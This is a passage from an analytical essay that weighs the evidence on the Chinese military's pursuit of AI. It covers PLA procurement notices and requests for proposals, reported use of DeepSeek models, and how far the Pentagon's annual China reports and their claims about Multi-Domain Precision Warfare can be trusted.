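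Readers can't calculate a trend by comparing the 2025 study with the 2020 one. The 2025 study used a different definition of AI and left 1,222 single-contract winners unclassified, whereas the 2020 study counted all suppliers, most of which had won only one contract. The 2,090 notices with prices in the 2025 study totaled $535.5 million over two years, or roughly $366 million a year when scaled by the method used above for 2020. This is three times the 2020 figure, but the changes in definition and sample could account for much of the difference. Within the 2025 study, comparing May to December of each year is safer than comparing full years, because some notices from early 2023 are missing. The number of awards in those months rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent, although McFaul and colleagues report it as 16 percent.

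Both studies warn that US restrictions miss most suppliers. In 2020 only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8 percent, appeared on the US export-control, investment or military-company lists that CSET checked. One unlisted firm, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, won a contract to supply sensor equipment to CASC, and a business directory described it mainly as a distributor of American and Japanese instruments. Unlisted suppliers still faced legal limits on which American products they could pass on, because the US government already presumed that it would refuse licences for security-sensitive goods going to known military users in China, whichever company handled the sale. The practical difficulty is identifying the final user.

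### What requests for proposals add

A request for proposals often contains far more detail than an award notice, including what a unit wants, how well the product must perform and when the unit needs it. An award notice shows that a buyer chose a supplier, and often the price, but its title may be as vague as "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". A request may attract no acceptable bid, and buyers also change their minds, as in the 2,845 notices from 2020 that modified or annulled earlier ones. Fedasiuk and colleagues went too far when they wrote that awards signal "ultimately, capability", because neither type of document shows that a supplier delivered, that the product worked or that a unit uses it.

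Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) based *China's Military AI Wish List* on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests using keywords and the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals, and focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

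Many of the requests are specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace people's faces in videos. Others were for software to recognize submarines from sonar data, predict social unrest from news and social media, or track satellites. Most requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign that the projects were experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons and could not say whether any of the projects had led to a working system.

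The requests give Kania's view of command more support than the 2020 awards did. Units asked for tools to combine intelligence, forecast events and help commanders plan, so the interest extends beyond journal articles. But Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants such tools because it distrusts its officers' judgement, and they support this explanation with an earlier article by one of them, Bresnick, rather than with anything in the requests.

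Readers also can't check how common each kind of request was. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by use because many were vague or covered several tasks. That was reasonable, but it means no count supports phrases such as "persistent focus" on maritime surveillance. They also included some doubtful cases. An "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can refer to any object that a sensor detects. The requests have since gone offline, and the researchers did not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. They invite readers to contact them about sources, but for now outsiders have to trust their selection and quotations.

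### DeepSeek and other language models

Large language models barely figured in the 2020 contracts. By 2025 PLA buyers were requesting them by name, most prominently models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They described this as a small number compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the platform posted daily. CSET's 2020 collection averages only about 270 a day. Either CSET captured a small fraction of the notices or the larger figure counts something else, so converting "dozens" into a percentage would be unwise.

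Reuters published its own investigation at the same time, after reviewing hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations in 2025, according to Taiwan News, and also reported military use of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Reuters had seen the Jamestown article in advance but could not verify all of the tenders behind it, according to the version in the Taipei Times (2025). The investigation also appeared in TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) and in several trade publications, so multiple reports of the same claim may all come from one source.

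The examples in this coverage vary in strength. DroneXL (2025) reports that Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry, filed a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets. The filing shows that researchers worked out an idea and wanted to protect it, but not that they built a swarm. The Norinco P60, a vehicle that the state-owned arms maker unveiled in February 2025 as "powered by DeepSeek", does exist, but the evidence for what DeepSeek does in it is publicity and should be treated like a company brochure.

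The PLA purchasing requests that CSET collected are firmer evidence of demand. They show that by the end of 2024 PLA units wanted DeepSeek models and advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick used PLA procurement documents to argue for tighter chip controls in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They published it just before a US House committee was due to discuss bills on such controls, and they probably picked examples that help their case.

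Purchasing records probably understate the PLA's use of these models. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish versions that anyone can download, so a PLA laboratory can run one on computers it already owns without issuing a purchasing notice. For the same reason, a request that names DeepSeek does not show that the company was working with the PLA.

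## Judging the Pentagon's annual reports

Readers can check an analyst's conclusion against Chinese articles and purchasing notices, at least while those documents stay online. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military also draws on secret intelligence, which outside researchers don't have, but it seldom shows what supports a particular claim.

Congress ordered the report, in classified and unclassified versions, in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2000. The required topics include the PLA's strategy and operational concepts over the next 20 years. The newest and twenty-fifth edition, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), came out on 23 December 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The 2025 edition mostly covers 2024, so its account of Chinese AI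 is about two years old, and its account of the CMC predates the removals of August 2026. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) uses information up to 14 March 2026, but it covers the whole world and has about a page on AI.

The 2024 edition drew on both intelligence and open sources, according to AFP's *Key facts from the Pentagon's annual China military report* (2024). The public text rarely shows which kind of source supports a claim. The 2025 edition's passages on strategy refer to "one text", "another text" and "authoritative PLA texts" without giving a title, author or publisher. Some of these may come from the AMS, but readers can't tell. The 2024 edition's chapter on military-civil fusion names the academy only in a list of military schools and research bodies. The same chapter does name Major General Hu Xiaofeng, the NDU professor whose lecture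 on Deep Green was cited by Kania, as recommending generative AI for war games, so readers can at least see that this is one professor's recommendation.

### How the main claims entered the reports

C4ISRNET's *China moves toward new ‘intelligentized’ approach to warfare, says Pentagon* reported that by 2020 the Pentagon was describing a Chinese shift towards intelligentized warfare, driven by AI, cloud computing, big data, quantum information and unmanned systems. Defense One's *China Rapidly Increasing Nuclear, Naval, and Next-Gen Tech, Pentagon Warns* (2020) quoted a passage in which the Pentagon said the PLA believed AI would speed up combat, so commanders would need information processed faster. The Pentagon cited unmanned boats and tests of unmanned tanks as examples of progress.

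The 2027 goal first appeared in the Department of Defense's 2021 report because the party had announced it only in October 2020. The Pentagon interpreted the goal as networking the PLA into a "system of systems" for intelligentized warfare. The public Chinese wording calls for faster progress on all three stages of modernization together, and includes no test that outsiders could use to judge whether the PLA has succeeded.

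In its 2022 report, the Department of Defense wrote that the PLA "began discussing" a new core operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare (MDPW), in 2021. The U.S. Air Force's *China Military Power Report Examines Changes in Beijing's Strategy* reports that a defence official presented the concept in almost the same words at the report's launch.

News coverage is a poor guide to when a claim first appeared. Defense One's *Pentagon’s annual China-power report notes nuclear, influence threats* (2024) said in its subheading that the new edition "takes note of intelligentized warfare", but the same outlet had quoted the Pentagon on that subject four years earlier.

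### What "probably" and "likely" mean

The Pentagon's annual reports use the vocabulary of intelligence analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' published standard, defines "likely" and "probably" as a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 percent. These percentages are only a guide, because the reports come from the Office of the Secretary of Defense and not from an intelligence agency, but the words still mark a claim as inference.

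A sentence without such a word is harder to read. It may repeat a published Chinese document or rest on intelligence. It may also be an interpretation that has lost its hedge, as happened with the 2027 goals in the 2025 edition. In the body of the report, the Pentagon links the goals to three capabilities:

- "Strategic decisive victory" likely requires the ability to win a war at acceptable cost, and the PLA probably has in mind a war over Taiwan in which the United States takes part.
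- "Strategic counterbalance" likely requires enough nuclear and other deterrent power to restrain American involvement.
- "Strategic deterrence and control" likely requires enough force to keep other countries from joining in or taking advantage.

The Pentagon adds that China has not published significant requirements for the goals. In the executive summary, the Pentagon drops the hedges and writes that Beijing expects to have the means by the end of 2027 to win a war over Taiwan. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the summary's version. Neither version states that China has decided to attack.

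### Guidelines that nobody outside can read

The military strategic guidelines are secret, so the Pentagon has to infer any change in them. It judges that the CMC "probably" began revising the 2019 guidelines in late 2022. In its congress report that year, the party told the PLA to study "informationized and intelligent warfare" and to update its strategic guidance. PLA authors have since written much about Ukraine and about pressure from the United States. The Pentagon expects the changes to be minor, with renewed attention to intelligentization and great-power competition.

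The Pentagon then writes that the PLA's "revised military strategy" reveals growing comfort with escalation, as though it had the document. It may have it, but the public evidence is a set of unnamed texts, so the earlier "probably" should also apply to every claim that depends on that judgment.

The Pentagon also judges that the 2019 revision "probably reflects major changes" from the 2014 guidelines. Wuthnow and Fravel searched for such changes and found none. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow 2026), a set of slides for a course at the US National Defense University, still lists the same main opponent, geographical direction, kind of war to prepare for and main form of operations for the 2014 and 2019 strategies. The Pentagon may have unpublished information. But Wuthnow and Fravel explained what they searched for and where, so readers who haven't seen that information have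 better grounds for accepting their finding.

### AI in the 2025 edition

An operational concept is a general design for winning a certain kind of war, more concrete than the guidelines and less binding than doctrine. As the Pentagon describes MDPW, it would work roughly like this:

1. Satellites, aircraft, ships and radars feed a single network that also carries orders.
2. Software using big data and AI sorts the information quickly.
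3. Commanders use the results to find weak points in the network that holds US forces together.
4. A central command combines forces from several services against those points.

Multi-Domain Precision Warfare (MDPW) has the same aim as the older concept of system destruction warfare, and it uses AI mainly to speed up analysis and decisions. The Pentagon describes all of this with conditional verbs. Elsewhere, the 2025 edition says the PLA is still developing its theory, doctrine and concepts for intelligentized warfare, so MDPW is better read as a design than as a description of how Chinese forces can fight now.

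The PLA wants to test such designs in war games and simulations, which it believes make plans more "scientific". Staff officers would simulate different courses of action and show a commander the likely results. The PLA also practises against professional "blue forces" that copy American equipment, organization and tactics. The Pentagon judges that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add more AI to its wargaming. CASIA-Prophet's win over human teams in 2017 makes that judgement easy to accept, but it doesn't establish how good the simulations are. If they model American behaviour incorrectly, adding AI will produce wrong answers faster.

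The Pentagon writes that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American language models in 2024. It lists three military uses: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring content for influence operations. Any army could use a language model for these. The passage is less specific than the purchasing requests that CSET collected. It names no model or PLA unit, and states only that military-civil fusion, through conferences, research funds and shared laboratories, gives the PLA an "opportunity" to use private breakthroughs.

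The passage on chips is more mixed. Through 2024, China was behind the West in the most advanced graphics processors, which are used to train and run large AI models, and was looking for workarounds. The Pentagon's example is a laser component that the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics developed for a photonic chip, which handles data with light. The Pentagon judges that the component will "likely" help China use future chips for intelligentization. The passage gives no production date and names no weapon that would use the chip, so the example is evidence of little beyond research.

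### Is MDPW really the core concept?

The Pentagon's wording on MDPW has become firmer. In 2022 it wrote that the PLA had begun discussing the concept. The 2024 edition still put "core operational concept" in quotation marks. In December 2025 the Pentagon stated flatly that MDPW "is the PLA’s core operational concept", although it still based this on PLA writings having discussed the idea since 2021. A US Army report quoted in Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Report* goes further and says the PLA adopted the concept in 2021.

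One sentence in the 2024 edition refers to MDPW's appearance in China's updated doctrine and strategic guidelines. But the guidelines are secret. The Joint Operations Outline, the document at the top of current PLA doctrine, dates from November 2020, before the discussion of MDPW that the Pentagon describes. Officials may have seen the term in a later secret text, or they may have meant only that it appeared at around the same time as the updates. In 2025 the Pentagon wrote instead that MDPW was "likely" intended as a link between the guidelines and doctrine.

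Wuthnow (2024), *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, and its 2026 version both name "multi-domain integrated joint ops" on the slide about core operational concepts. Both also refer to "multi-domain precision warfare" (MDPW) on a slide about weapons, and a backup slide calls MDPW a new core operational concept. Because the two versions use both names in the same way, they are not evidence that the PLA dropped one for the other. Wuthnow describes multi-domain integrated joint operations as combining precision strike with big data and AI to find and hit targets in the enemy's systems, which is very close to the Pentagon's description of MDPW.

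Multi-domain integrated joint operations and MDPW may both be official terms that belong to different levels. The NDU's 2020 strategy textbook describes multi-domain integrated joint operations as the basic form of operations, meaning the general way the services fight together. The Pentagon places MDPW below the guidelines, as a concept for beating the United States in particular. The open evidence is better for the joint-operations phrase, because readers can find it in the NDU textbook, while the Pentagon gives no titles for the writings on MDPW.

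Other American specialists give MDPW less prominence. Cozad's 2023 slides for NDIA, an American defence-industry association, list it as one of six operational concepts, alongside "control warfare" and "vital-point annihilation". Slides from the US National Defense University call systems confrontation the PLA's "basic operational method". DKI APCSS's *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* (2026) also treats the contest between operational systems as central to PLA doctrine. These specialists agree on the underlying theory but differ over what to call the newest concept and how highly to rank it. Their agreement is not fully independent, because the university and DKI APCSS both belong to the Defense Department, and Wuthnow's slides cite the annual report on spending. Until a clearly authoritative Chinese document turns up, it is safer to say that the Pentagon calls MDPW the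 PLA's core concept.

### A rival's assessment

The Defense Department has a stake in how strong the PLA looks, because members of Congress who read its annual report also vote on its budget. The department has called China its "pacing challenge", the rival against which it measures its own forces. Its *2022 Report on Military and Security Developments* describes the annual report as an "authoritative assessment" of that challenge.

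The Pentagon's record on nuclear weapons doesn't look like steady exaggeration. Its 2020 report put China's stockpile in the low 200s and forecast that it would at least double within ten years. By mid-2024 the Pentagon's estimate had passed 600. If that estimate is right, the 2020 forecast was much too cautious. The 2025 report said warhead production had slowed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But warheads need factories and missile silos, some of which satellites can photograph, so a good record on nuclear weapons is weak evidence that the Pentagon reads PLA theory correctly.

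The reports also describe Chinese weakness at length. The 2024 edition listed poor commanders and weaknesses in long-distance logistics and urban warfare, and had a special section on corruption. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson 2026) summed up the 2025 edition as "simultaneous disruption and progress". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026) provides an outside check on readiness, using accounts from military operators and officials in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere, many of whom had encountered the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. Most of these people did not want to be named, so readers again must take some of the evidence on trust.

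The tone of the reports changes with the administration. The 2024 preface described a China intent on reshaping the international order. A year later, the preface described relations as the strongest in many years and denied any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’* linked this language to President Trump's security strategy. The assessments changed much less. The 2025 edition still describes a growing threat to the American homeland, and its account of MDPW closely follows the previous year's. That continuity suggests that politics did not change the analysis, but repeating a claim from one edition to the next does not add evidence for it.

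The 2025 edition is also much shorter, at 100 pages. Its predecessor had 182, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Pentagon update on the Chinese military* (2024). The new edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out much of the background, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025), a post on Erickson's website, so a claim missing from it hasn't necessarily been retracted. In 2024, the Pentagon wrote that the PLA expected to field "algorithmic warfare" capabilities by 2030. The 2025 chapter on emerging technology doesn't repeat this, and a reader can't tell whether officials changed their minds or cut it to save space.

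The best reason to take the Pentagon's unhedged statements seriously is its access to intelligence. For example, it dates the 2027 goal to an expanded CMC meeting in late 2019, almost a year before the public announcement, but gives no source. It could well know this from intelligence, but outsiders cannot confirm the claim without a Chinese document or a memoir.

Beijing regularly rejects the reports as exaggerating a Chinese threat and insists that its defence policy is defensive. Its 2019 white paper states, "We will not attack unless we are attacked". The Pentagon replies that China's strategy of "active defense" allows offensive and even pre-emptive operations. Both descriptions can be true, since a government may regard its aims as defensive and still plan to strike early. Beijing's general denial does not address the specific claims about MDPW and the 2022 revision, which it could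 let the public check by releasing the guidelines.
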